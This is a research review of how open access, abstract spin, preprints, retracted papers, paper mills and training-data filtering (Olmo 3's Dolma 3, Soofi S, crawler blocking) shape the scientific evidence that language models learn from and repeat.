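*Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research* (2010) argues that open access causes articles to be cited more. It compared articles that authors had chosen to post with articles that their institutions required them to post, and found an equally large citation advantage for both. If authors' choices explained the advantage, it should have been smaller for the mandated articles. But authors don't always obey such mandates, so the mandated articles that were posted may still be partly self-selected.

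Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, randomly assigned 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals to open or subscription access, so authors did not choose which articles were free to read. The open articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 23% more unique visitors, but no advantage in citations after about a year, when 59% had been cited, compared with 63% of the subscription articles. A year is a short time for citations, and most people who write physiology papers probably have a library that subscribes. Still, the result is stronger evidence than most of the literature. According to *On the culture of open access* (2023), a systematic review judged 131 studies of the citation advantage, about 98% of those it assessed, to be at high risk of bias.

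Most likely, free access brings many more readers and selection accounts for a good part of the additional citations. Both effects matter for models. If authors prefer to open work that will attract attention, and positive findings attract more of it than null ones, then positive findings are overrepresented among open papers. This is inferred from citations and magazine-style covers, and nobody has confirmed it by looking at the papers' results. The extra readers matter because some of them write documents that a crawler might collect. *Effects of Open Access* also found that patents, news stories and court documents refer to open papers significantly more often.

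### What the abstract leaves out

In Davis and colleagues' experiment, the open articles also had 24% fewer abstract downloads. Presumably some readers who could open the full paper skipped the abstract page, while those who met a paywall could read only the abstract. AI systems that search the literature are often limited to abstracts too. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, note that many existing tools for answering questions from scientific papers use only abstracts because of licensing. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, list the limits of the open-access literature among the constraints on their AI research system.

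An abstract has perhaps 250 words for a paper of several thousand, so researchers must choose what to include. One risk is spin, wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data warrant. Boutron and colleagues (2010) studied 72 reports of randomised trials in which the main outcome was not statistically significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical case, a trial of a breast cancer drug whose main outcome was the time until the disease got worse. The new drug did not do significantly better than the old one. The published abstract nevertheless concluded that it was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it, and reported that patients who responded to the new drug did so for longer. Other researchers rewrote the abstract without spin and concluded that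 the new drug was not more effective.

Full papers contain spin as well. Boutron and colleagues found it in the conclusions of 50% of the main texts, compared with 58% of the abstracts. A model that reads only the conclusions would therefore gain little from getting past the paywall. The full text is more useful for its tables and secondary results, which allow a careful reader to disagree with the conclusion.

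An abstract can also mislead by leaving findings out, which Duyx and colleagues (2019) call abstract reporting bias. In studies of diesel exhaust and cancer, which often report on many types of tumour, they found that abstracts were more likely to include the bladder cancer result when it showed a link than when it didn't. A null result might appear only in a table, where a search of titles and abstracts would miss it.

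A paywall can favour positive findings even if open and closed papers reach the same conclusions, because abstracts may include positive findings more often than null ones. Suppose that a paywall closes half of the papers on each side of a claim. If each paper counts as either present or absent, the paywall's ratio in the selection formula is 1. But the abstracts of the closed papers are still visible. If, to take invented figures, 80% of the positive findings and 40% of the null ones appear in abstracts, the closed half has a ratio of 2. All findings in the open half are visible, so across both halves 90% of the positive findings and 70% of the null ones are visible, which gives the paywall an overall ratio of about 1.3.

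### How models read abstracts

Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects models. They used 30 real abstracts from cancer trials, all with non-significant main outcomes and all containing spin, and versions that Boutron and colleagues had rewritten without spin for a 2014 experiment. Generic labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names so that readers could not rely on what they already knew. Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. The difference was 0.71 points for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the 2014 experiment.

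The models were not simply unable to recognise spin. When asked whether an abstract contained any, they were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yet the models that were best at detecting spin still reacted to it more strongly than the experts did. Telling a model about the spin, or asking it to check first, reduced the effect:

| Reader | Extra benefit seen in the spun version (points out of 10) |
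|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.71 |
| Models, no help | 3.38 |
| Models, given their own earlier verdict on whether there was spin | 2.59 |
| Models, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to look for spin and then give a rating | 1.14 |

These numbers probably overstate how much wording alone sways a model, because the rewritten abstracts differ from the originals in their facts as well as their tone. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten version drops a comparison that favoured the new drug and adds the death rates, which did not favour it, so a sensible reader could rate the two versions differently. But the human experts saw the same pairs, so the differences in facts cannot easily explain why the models reacted almost five times as strongly, unless the models also use more of the rating scale.

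The average effect was smaller, 1.99 points, on a larger and less carefully made set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine. GPT-4o wrote the spin-free versions of these abstracts, and there were no human ratings for comparison. Giving models their own verdicts did not help on this set, but giving them the correct verdicts lowered the effect to 1.05 points. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

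Spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and they rated the benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. Because these models were themselves susceptible to spin, and no members of the public took part, the experiment does not show how much the summaries would mislead patients.

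Models can add exaggerations of their own. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their scientific source texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the sources. A typical overgeneralisation turns "the drug reduced pain in these patients" into "the drug reduces pain". The worst of the ten models did this in 26 to 73% of cases, even though the researchers asked for accuracy in some prompts. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people. A model working from a spun abstract could repeat the abstract's exaggeration and add another, although neither study measured the combined effect.

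Both experiments gave models a text to read, so they are most relevant to answers that depend on search. They did not test what happens when a model is trained on thousands of spun abstracts, along with other documents that may contradict them.

### Does the full text help?

Polzak and colleagues' test, MedEvidence, comes closer to measuring how much a paywall limits a model. It has 284 questions from 100 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers collect and assess all the studies on a medical question. The possible answers are that an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, that the data are insufficient, or that the effect is uncertain. The researchers gave 24 models the same studies the reviewers used, in full where an open copy was available and otherwise as abstracts. The best model, DeepSeek V3, gave answers that matched the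 reviewers' 62% of the time.

They then repeated the test with abstracts only. Most of the best models did worse. DeepSeek R1, for instance, was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than with full texts. Most of the weakest models improved, and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model, gained the most, at 24.8 points. It probably did worse with full texts because the researchers had limited it to 16,000 tokens at a time, so it had to work through long papers in pieces. Limits like this have become less of a problem as models have improved, so the stronger models' results are a better guide to how current models perform.

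The gain was small, at 4.8 points, but the test was not well suited to revealing a large one. Only 114 of the 329 studies had an open full text, so for many questions the model saw the same material both times. The researchers also had to throw out questions that the available text could not answer, most often because the abstract omitted the outcome or gave no clear figures for it. A full paper would help most with those questions.

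Access to the full text also didn't stop models from accepting studies' findings uncritically. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every source study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, but only 41% when none did. One question was whether daily testing of school contacts led to more coronavirus infections than isolating them for ten days. The only source study was free to read, and the reviewers called the effect uncertain, partly because many test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but answered that there was no difference, without mentioning the missing data. All the other models also got the question wrong.

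### When abstracts disappear too

Even abstracts are not always available to machines. OpenAlex used to supply abstracts from nearly all the large publishers, but it removed Springer Nature's in 2022 and Elsevier's in 2024, after the companies objected. The abstracts are still on the publishers' websites, and many biomedical ones are in PubMed, the US government's free index, so a web crawler may still collect them. The removals mainly affect search tools and datasets built on open indexes, especially outside medicine.

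The removals depend on a paper's publisher, not its findings, so they should mostly leave such tools with less information rather than biased information. The titles that remain are a poor substitute. Boutron and colleagues found spin in 13 of the 72 titles they examined, and a title seldom has room for a result that would correct the spin.

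## Preprints and retracted papers

A paywalled article often has a free version elsewhere, usually a preprint that the authors posted before peer review. A crawler can also pick up papers that journals have retracted, because copies can remain on other websites. The evidence is fairly reassuring about preprints but not about retracted papers.

### How much preprints change

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints in biology and medicine with the versions that journals later published. Four readers marked each change in meaning. More than half of the abstracts had small changes that softened, strengthened or otherwise altered a conclusion. Larger changes were less common, and only one published abstract contradicted its preprint.

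Later studies looked more closely at medicine. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) examined clinical studies from medRxiv, a preprint server that one of the researchers had co-founded. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) covered only randomised trials, and *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) covered only studies of how to prevent disease.

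| Study | Preprints compared with journal versions | Conclusion changed in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 in total: COVID-19 | 17.2% |
| | Other subjects | 7.2% |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies | 3.8% |
| Sommer and colleagues | 161 prevention studies | 3.1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 COVID-19 trials | 1.7% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which version of the preprint the researchers used and what they counted as a change. Brierley and colleagues started from the first version posted and counted any distinct change in a main conclusion. Janda and colleagues used the last version posted before the journal accepted the paper, so authors had already had a chance to fix their mistakes. Bai and colleagues counted only switches between "the treatment works" and "it doesn't".

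The numbers changed more often than the conclusions, but usually not by much. In Janda and colleagues' sample, 81% of the pairs that gave numerical results for the main outcome had identical results. Of the 101 pairs that differed, only 5 had an effect that changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. In 4.4% of Sommer and colleagues' pairs, the size of the main effect changed by more than 25%. Among the trials whose results changed, Bai and colleagues found a median ratio between the new and old odds ratios of 1.01, so the effects did not systematically shrink or grow in the journal versions.

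Peer review also improves how fully a paper describes what the researchers did, though only slightly. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, checked 56 preprints and their journal versions against a list of items such as the statistical test used and whether the experimenters knew which group was which. The preprints reported 67.6% of the applicable items and the journal versions 72.3%. Without conflict-of-interest statements, which journals usually require anyway, the gain fell from 4.7 percentage points to 3.3. In 27% of the pairs, the journal version reported less than the preprint.

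On average, then, a model that reads the preprint instead of the journal article learns much the same thing, but the exceptions can matter. One COVID-19 trial in Bai and colleagues' sample first appeared as a preprint with a positive result. The authors withdrew the preprint after finding errors in their analysis, and the journal article reported a negative result. If such a corrected article is behind a paywall, the free full text supports the old conclusion and only the journal abstract contradicts it.

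### Preprints that never reach a journal

All of these comparisons leave out preprints that no journal published, which probably include many of the worst ones. Janda and colleagues found that 77% of the 1,399 new preprints posted on medRxiv in September 2020 had reached a journal two years later. Sommer and colleagues found 49%, but allowed only 12 months for publication. In other fields, about 25% of economics working papers and 36% of papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, never reach a journal, according to estimates collected by Clancy in *No editors -> no publication bias?*. The arXiv estimate counts only journals in Web of Science.

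Little is known about why some preprints are never published. Sommer and colleagues wrote to 152 authors of unpublished preprints, and 12 replied. Seven said a journal had rejected the paper, and three said they lacked time. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* points out that some unpublished preprints may report negative results or projects that ran out of money, which their authors never meant to send to a journal.

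Bai and colleagues have better evidence on which preprinted trials reach journals. Trials with a low risk of bias were published at about three times the rate of trials with a high risk, and trials with more than 1,000 participants at about twice the rate of those with 200 or fewer. Positive trials, however, were published at only 1.13 times the rate of negative ones (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.64). A collection of preprints will therefore contain a larger share of small and unreliable trials than a collection of journal articles, but it may not contain a larger share of positive ones. The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Selection for positive results may also have happened before the trials were posted as preprints, since 64% of them were positive.

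The wording of preprints may be a bigger problem than their results. *Pandemic scientific data sharing recommendations* cites a study in which one in five randomised trials posted as preprints was still unpublished a year later. The unpublished reports were less complete than the published ones and contained more spin.

### What preprints add

The strongest argument for preprints is speed. The COVID-19 trials in Bai and colleagues' sample took a median of 186 days to go from preprint to journal. A preprint from the British RECOVERY trial reported that the steroid dexamethasone benefited COVID-19 patients, and doctors adopted the drug as standard care before the journal article appeared. A model whose training data ended between the preprint and the article could have learned about the result only from the preprint or from people who had read it.

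Preprint servers could also reduce publication bias, because they do not reject papers for having dull results. Carozza, in a post for the preprint advocacy group ASAPbio, analysed 174,208 preprints on the biology server bioRxiv, which requires authors to label their work as new, confirmatory or contradictory. Before 2019, about 70% of preprints with new results were later published in a journal, compared with 50 to 60% of confirmatory and contradictory ones. Journals thus favoured new results by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, and a corpus that includes the preprints avoids this particular bias.

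But researchers seem to post few null results on preprint servers. Only 1.3% of authors labelled their preprints "confirmatory" and 0.5% "contradictory", although some null results may be labelled "new". Clancy attributes the shortage to a pattern found by Franco and colleagues, that researchers never write up most null results. In economics, suspiciously many results only just reach statistical significance, and Clancy notes that this is already true of preprints. Researchers therefore seem to choose publishable results before any editor sees them. A large comparison across the sciences found smaller effects in theses, preprints and other work outside journals, but the difference explained only about 1% of the variation between studies.

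Preprints can also make some subjects overrepresented in a corpus. In Carneiro and colleagues' samples from 2016, neuroscience made up 45% of the bioRxiv preprints and 9% of the journal articles. None of the preprints were clinical trials, compared with 12% of the journal articles. Medical researchers have since taken up preprints, but a corpus of older preprints would contain far more neuroscience than research on treatments.

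### The surge in submissions

Most of the evidence so far comes from preprints written before ChatGPT. The number of preprints has grown very quickly since then. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years.

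arXiv's volunteer moderators check that a submission is suitable, but they do not carry out peer review. Boboris writes that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could produce, and that AI tools have removed it. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes two kinds of paper that arXiv complained about. "Thin" papers have little content, and "salami" papers divide one piece of research into several slices. Slicing matters for a training corpus because one study then counts as several documents, and researchers with a positive result may have more reason to slice it.

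On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and called the limit a stopgap. Rejected papers count toward it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is now limiting published science to what its moderators have time to handle, even though AI lets careful researchers work faster too.

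Submissions kept growing despite the cap. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month is too short to judge the cap's effect. A limit on papers per person also does little to separate good papers from bad ones.

### Paper mills and AI-written papers

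Some papers in open collections are fakes. Companies called paper mills sell them to researchers who need more publications or citations. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts" (2025)* describes how older mills copied text from existing papers and ran it through paraphrasing software to evade plagiarism checks. If an open-access journal accepts a fake paper, a crawler can collect it like any other article.

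The software often replaced technical terms with near-synonyms that no scientist would use. *Tortured phrases (2021)* lists examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "colossal information" for big data and "haze figuring" for fog computing. Researchers have since built a program that searches the literature for these phrases. A person then checks each suspicious paper, because papers about tortured phrases contain them too. The program can only find mills that leave such phrases in their papers, and a modern language model can reword a paragraph without producing them. The number of papers it finds is therefore a minimum for the size of the problem.

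Most papers with AI-written sentences are not fakes. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2024 language models had substantially modified 17.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv and 5% in mathematics. Many authors were probably just improving their English. Smyth and Cunningham also measured how much more often words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous", appeared in 2024 abstracts than in the same field in 2020. The excess was larger in review papers than in original research papers.

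A concentration of AI text in reviews is worrying because reviews retell other people's findings. If a model drafts a review partly from what it learned in training, its existing beliefs enter the literature as a summary of the evidence. According to Avasthi, arXiv announced in 2025 that review articles and position papers must pass peer review before it accepts them.

### When a model's output becomes training text

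AI-written papers in an open collection can end up in the next model's training corpus. Whether this strengthens a bias depends on how the first model turns its beliefs into text. Suppose a corpus contains 60 documents that support a claim and 40 that do not, and a model then writes 50 more. If those 50 follow the same proportions, the totals become 90 and 60, and the odds stay at 1.5 to 1. If the model always gives the more common answer, the totals become 110 and 40, and the odds rise to 2.75 to 1. Neither case adds a new study, so even the first makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Authors can interrupt this cycle by checking the original papers.

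Such loops are hard to observe because a repeated claim usually has nothing to show where it came from. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a rare exception. It sounds like a laboratory technique but has no meaning. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology traced it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Digitisation had joined "vegetative" from one column of text to "electron microscopy" from the next. Decades later the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

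The three researchers then gave language models passages from the old papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. A comparison of the models' training data suggested that Common Crawl was the most likely source. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By then Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, though some of these errors may have come from translation rather than a model.

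The case shows that a scanning error can survive several generations of training and that models can output it for people writing new papers. It is little evidence of how common this is. Researchers could find the phrase only because no correct paper would contain it. They couldn't find a false claim about a drug this way, because it looks just like a true one.

### Why a retraction rarely reaches a model

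When a journal retracts a paper, it normally labels the article as retracted on its own website and publishes a separate notice, often only a paragraph long. The notice names the paper and gives a reason, but it may not describe the finding in the words a reader would use to ask about it. Copies of the original paper may remain in archives and on other websites without the label. News stories and papers that cited it before the retraction still describe its result as a fact. A model learns from all of these documents, and the notice is a tiny share of them.

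Keeping retracted papers in a corpus can considerably distort the odds in favour of a claim. Suppose 10 papers support a claim and 10 do not, and journals then retract 4 of the supporting ones. The odds in the remaining literature are 6 to 10. In a corpus that keeps the retracted papers, the odds are still 10 to 10, about 1.7 times too high, even before counting any texts that repeat the retracted findings.

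Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested whether models can identify retracted papers. Thelwall chose 161 retracted papers that had received unusually heavy attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three models the title and abstract of each paper and asked whether the paper had been retracted. The models had open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and they could not search the web.

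| Model | Retractions recognised | Retractions denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 of 161 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 of 161 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 retractions. Chance would have produced an average of about 0.5 shared retractions, so the correct answers were not lucky guesses. But the models' detailed explanations were usually wrong even when they recognised a retraction. For example, Gemma 3 correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductivity near room temperature but gave fabricated data as the reason, while the official notice cited problems with the materials, measurements and data processing.

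The test may underestimate what the models have learned, because they were prompted to answer "from its title and abstract". In many of the denials, the models took that instruction literally and answered that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A model might do better if asked to use everything it remembers. But these were some of the most talked-about retractions in science, so models have probably learned even less about ordinary ones.

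Thelwall also asked about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. Given only titles and abstracts, the models falsely claimed a retraction 28 times and answered correctly 48,803 times. Given full texts, they made 55 false claims, though nearly half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format. The set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given their full texts, the models recognised them in eight cases out of nine. The models can evidently use a label attached to a paper, so their difficulty is in connecting a paper with a retraction notice they encountered elsewhere.

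Even a model that very rarely mistakes a sound paper for a retracted one can give more false alarms than correct warnings, because retractions are rare. Suppose 10 papers in every 10,000 are retracted. If a model recognised 15% of them, the average in Thelwall's test, it would correctly flag 1 or 2. If it also wrongly flagged about 0.06% of sound papers, the error rate for titles and abstracts, it would give about 6 false alarms, and roughly four out of five of its warnings would be mistaken.

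These models also can't make up for missing notices by spotting bad papers themselves, because they flag almost every paper. When Thelwall asked whether the MDPI articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of them in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged more than 90% in most journals. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible errors, and both were too complex to confirm.

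In 2025 Thelwall and four colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time, including for a claim that other research had disproved more than a decade earlier. They also asked it to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Some of the positive answers about claims may have been right, since a retraction does not make every claim in a paper false, but its answers did not indicate that the source had been withdrawn.

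## How scientific text is collected, filtered and weighted for training

The leading AI companies do not disclose their training corpora, so the clearest view of how scientific papers get into one comes from an open language model, Olmo 3. Its developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publishes training data along with its models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the model's main corpus, Dolma 3. No step depends on what a paper concludes, but some steps could favour certain conclusions.

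### From 238 million PDFs to 108 million

The institute's crawler started from academic websites and paper repositories. It identified itself, obeyed each site's rules for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. By December 2024 it had gathered 238 million different PDFs, and 45% of them passed the filters.

| Step | PDFs left (millions) | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 238 | – |
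| Language, spam and text extraction | 160 | Documents that are not in English, spam, files that software cannot read properly |
| Near-duplicates | 156 | Documents at least 75% similar to another one |
| Personal information | 148 | Private documents such as bank statements |
| Final clean-up | 108 | Documents that are more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, and remaining foreign-language text |

The first filters removed 78 million documents. They kept only English text, so a Chinese or Brazilian study with no English version was excluded. Like differences in open access between countries, this can skew the corpus if researchers in different countries reach different conclusions. Software then converted the PDFs into plain text. When it failed on a page, a simpler program took over. The researchers dropped any document in which this happened on more than 1 page in 250, so one bad page was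 enough to exclude an ordinary paper. This rule probably affected poorly scanned older papers most.

Removing near-duplicates took out only 4 million PDFs, but it can discard corrections. If a filter keeps one copy from each group of similar documents without checking which is the corrected one, it can keep an outdated preprint or an unlabelled copy of a retracted paper.

The privacy filter probably removed few papers. Two of Google's small Gemma models classified each document based on its opening text, and the researchers allowed personal details in types of document written for publication, such as the authors' employers in a conference paper.

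The final clean-up, which included a filter against documents that were more than 30% tables, removed another 40 million documents. Few ordinary papers exceed that limit, but supplementary files and detailed trial reports may well. Since null results may appear only in tables, the filter could remove more of them than of positive results, though nobody seems to have checked.

Most of the 108 million surviving "science PDFs", as the institute calls them, are probably not journal articles. Only about 10 million of the papers from 2009 to 2024 in the Web of Science index are free to read. The rest of the PDFs presumably include papers outside the index, older papers, theses, reports and lecture slides.

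### The final mix

The researchers combined the PDFs with five other sources into a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. In the table, dividing a source's tokens in the mix by its available tokens gives the average number of copies.

| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Tokens in the mix (billions) | Share of the mix | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
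| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A token from the arXiv collection has about four times the weight of a token from an ordinary web page, and a token from an academic PDF about one and a half times. The arXiv collection ends in April 2023 and the Wikipedia collection in March 2023, although the model came out in late 2025. Papers from the recent surge in arXiv submissions could therefore enter the training data only through the PDFs or the web pages, which run to the end of 2024.

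The web pages come from 104 snapshots that Common Crawl took between 2013 and 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Removing duplicates reduces word-for-word copies of a university's press release to one, but it can keep every journalist's rewrite of the release, even though they all describe the same study.

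### What counts as good web text

A program then scored the remaining web pages for quality. As examples of good text, the researchers trained it on questions and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and on three collections of conversations and instructions for chatbots. Ordinary web pages served as the examples of poor text. The program learned which words and phrases distinguish the two groups, so a high score means that a page resembles a helpful answer, whether or not it is correct.

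The score decides how often a page appears in the corpus. Within each of 24 topics, the researchers ranked pages from worst (*x* = 0) to best (*x* = 1) and set the number of copies with the formula

copies = C(x − 0.4)ᵖ e^(λ(x − 0.4))

for pages above 0.4. They discarded the bottom 40%. They chose C, p and λ to give each topic the number of tokens they wanted, without repeating the best 5% of pages more than seven times on average.

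If p is 1, λ is 0, and the topic ends up with as many tokens as it started with, C is about 5.6. Pages in the top 5% then get an average of 3.2 copies, and pages between the 50th and 55th percentiles get 0.7. If every page supporting a claim were in the first group and every page against it were in the second, the filter would have a selection ratio of 4.6. That is an extreme case, and it is unknown whether positive findings score higher than null ones. But a confident, simple explanation probably resembles a forum answer more than a cautious technical one does, even if both describe the same study.

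In tests with small models, this way of repeating good pages worked better than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50%. In this phase, the researchers sorted the academic PDFs only by topic and did not apply the filter to them. The filter therefore affects web retellings of research, and papers crawled as web pages, more than papers that arrive as PDFs.

### How test scores set the weights

To decide how much of each source and topic to include, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different random mix of data. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models per category, or 120 for the 24 web topics. They gave every model the same tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. For each test, they fitted an equation that predicts the score from the mix, and they searched for the mix with the best predicted average score. They repeated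 data at most about four to seven times, which kept small sources from making up too much of the mix.

These tests are scored in bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The chosen mix had a much higher proportion of web pages about science, mathematics and software than the web itself. When checked on larger models, with 1 billion parameters, the mix lowered the average score by 0.056 bits per byte, but results got worse on 13 of the 54 tests.

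A different choice of tests would have produced a different corpus. On general questions, models scored 1.017 with the natural mix, 0.972 with a mix tuned for such questions, and 0.995 with a mix that balanced all three subjects (lower is better). The balanced mix improved the score by only about half as much as the tuned mix, but it did better on mathematics and programming. Tests with one right answer also don't measure whether a model knows that a literature is divided or that a third of the trials are missing, so a source that would help with those things gets no extra weight for it.

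Tiny models may also be poor judges of scientific papers. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the tiny models, and can store many more facts. *Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained both models on 5.37 trillion tokens that deliberately excluded scientific text, then continued training on a mix that included academic books and papers. Lightly filtered books and papers produced almost no improvement, even on questions drawn from scientific literature.

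The results improved after other language models cleaned up the text, explained technical terms and filled in missing steps of reasoning. With this version, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its comparison model by 2.95 points on general tests and 8.40 points on the scientific questions. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.12 and 5.60 points. A developer who judged raw papers by small models' test scores might therefore give the papers too little weight. One risk of rewriting is that the model doing it can add its existing beliefs to the paper.

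Test scores also guided the choice of text for Olmo 3's "midtraining", a second training phase of 100 billion tokens. Reddit discussions on academic subjects, which GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions, made up 5.9% of the tokens. They were included because they raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 3 points in a trial run. Academic PDFs supplied another 5.0%. Wikipedia passages, also turned into questions, supplied 3.0%, or 3 billion tokens, slightly more than Wikipedia and Wikibooks contributed to the whole first phase.

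### Other disclosed corpora

Few other developers publish this much detail. One recent exception is the publicly funded German consortium behind Soofi S, a German and English model. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source and how often they repeated it. English web text makes up 50.3% of the first phase. Academic papers and encyclopedias together make up 8.0%, while the comparable share in Dolma 3 is about 14.5%.

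Soofi S used about 20 trillion tokens in its first phase, so its smaller share of academic text, 8.0%, still comes to roughly 1.6 trillion tokens, almost twice the amount in Dolma 3. More academic text gives a model more chances to learn an obscure finding, but if web text grows faster, retellings can still outnumber the original papers by a wider margin.

In its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company SK Telecom describes using a small model, trained on a larger model's ratings, to score each web document from 0 to 4 for educational value. The required score varies by subject. The company lowered it in fields with a lot of rare knowledge, which a single standard might have removed. This should help models learn unusual facts, but neither educational value nor resemblance to Reddit answers is a test of truth.

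These developers also share sources. Soofi S and A.X K2 both take much of their English web text from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered version of Common Crawl, and Soofi S also uses PDFs from Dolma 3. A bias in one popular filter can therefore reach several models, which makes their agreement about a claim weaker evidence than it looks.

### Free to read but closed to crawlers

A page can be free for people to read but off limits to AI developers. Website owners set rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which can tell particular crawlers to avoid some or all pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025).

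Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate was 9.0% for educational sites, but that category covers much more than journals and repositories.

The clearest evidence that blocking can create bias comes from news sites. Using accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with only 3.7% of those rated low. That leaves 96.3% of the low-rated outlets open to the crawler, about 2.2 times the share of high-rated outlets (44.6%). If unreliable sites promote a false medical claim and reliable sites correct it, blocking alone could more than double the ratio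 of text supporting the claim to text correcting it, assuming each site publishes about the same amount.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75% of its sample blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure for all news outlets was 34.2%, partly because they counted a single crawler at a single time and included unreliable outlets.

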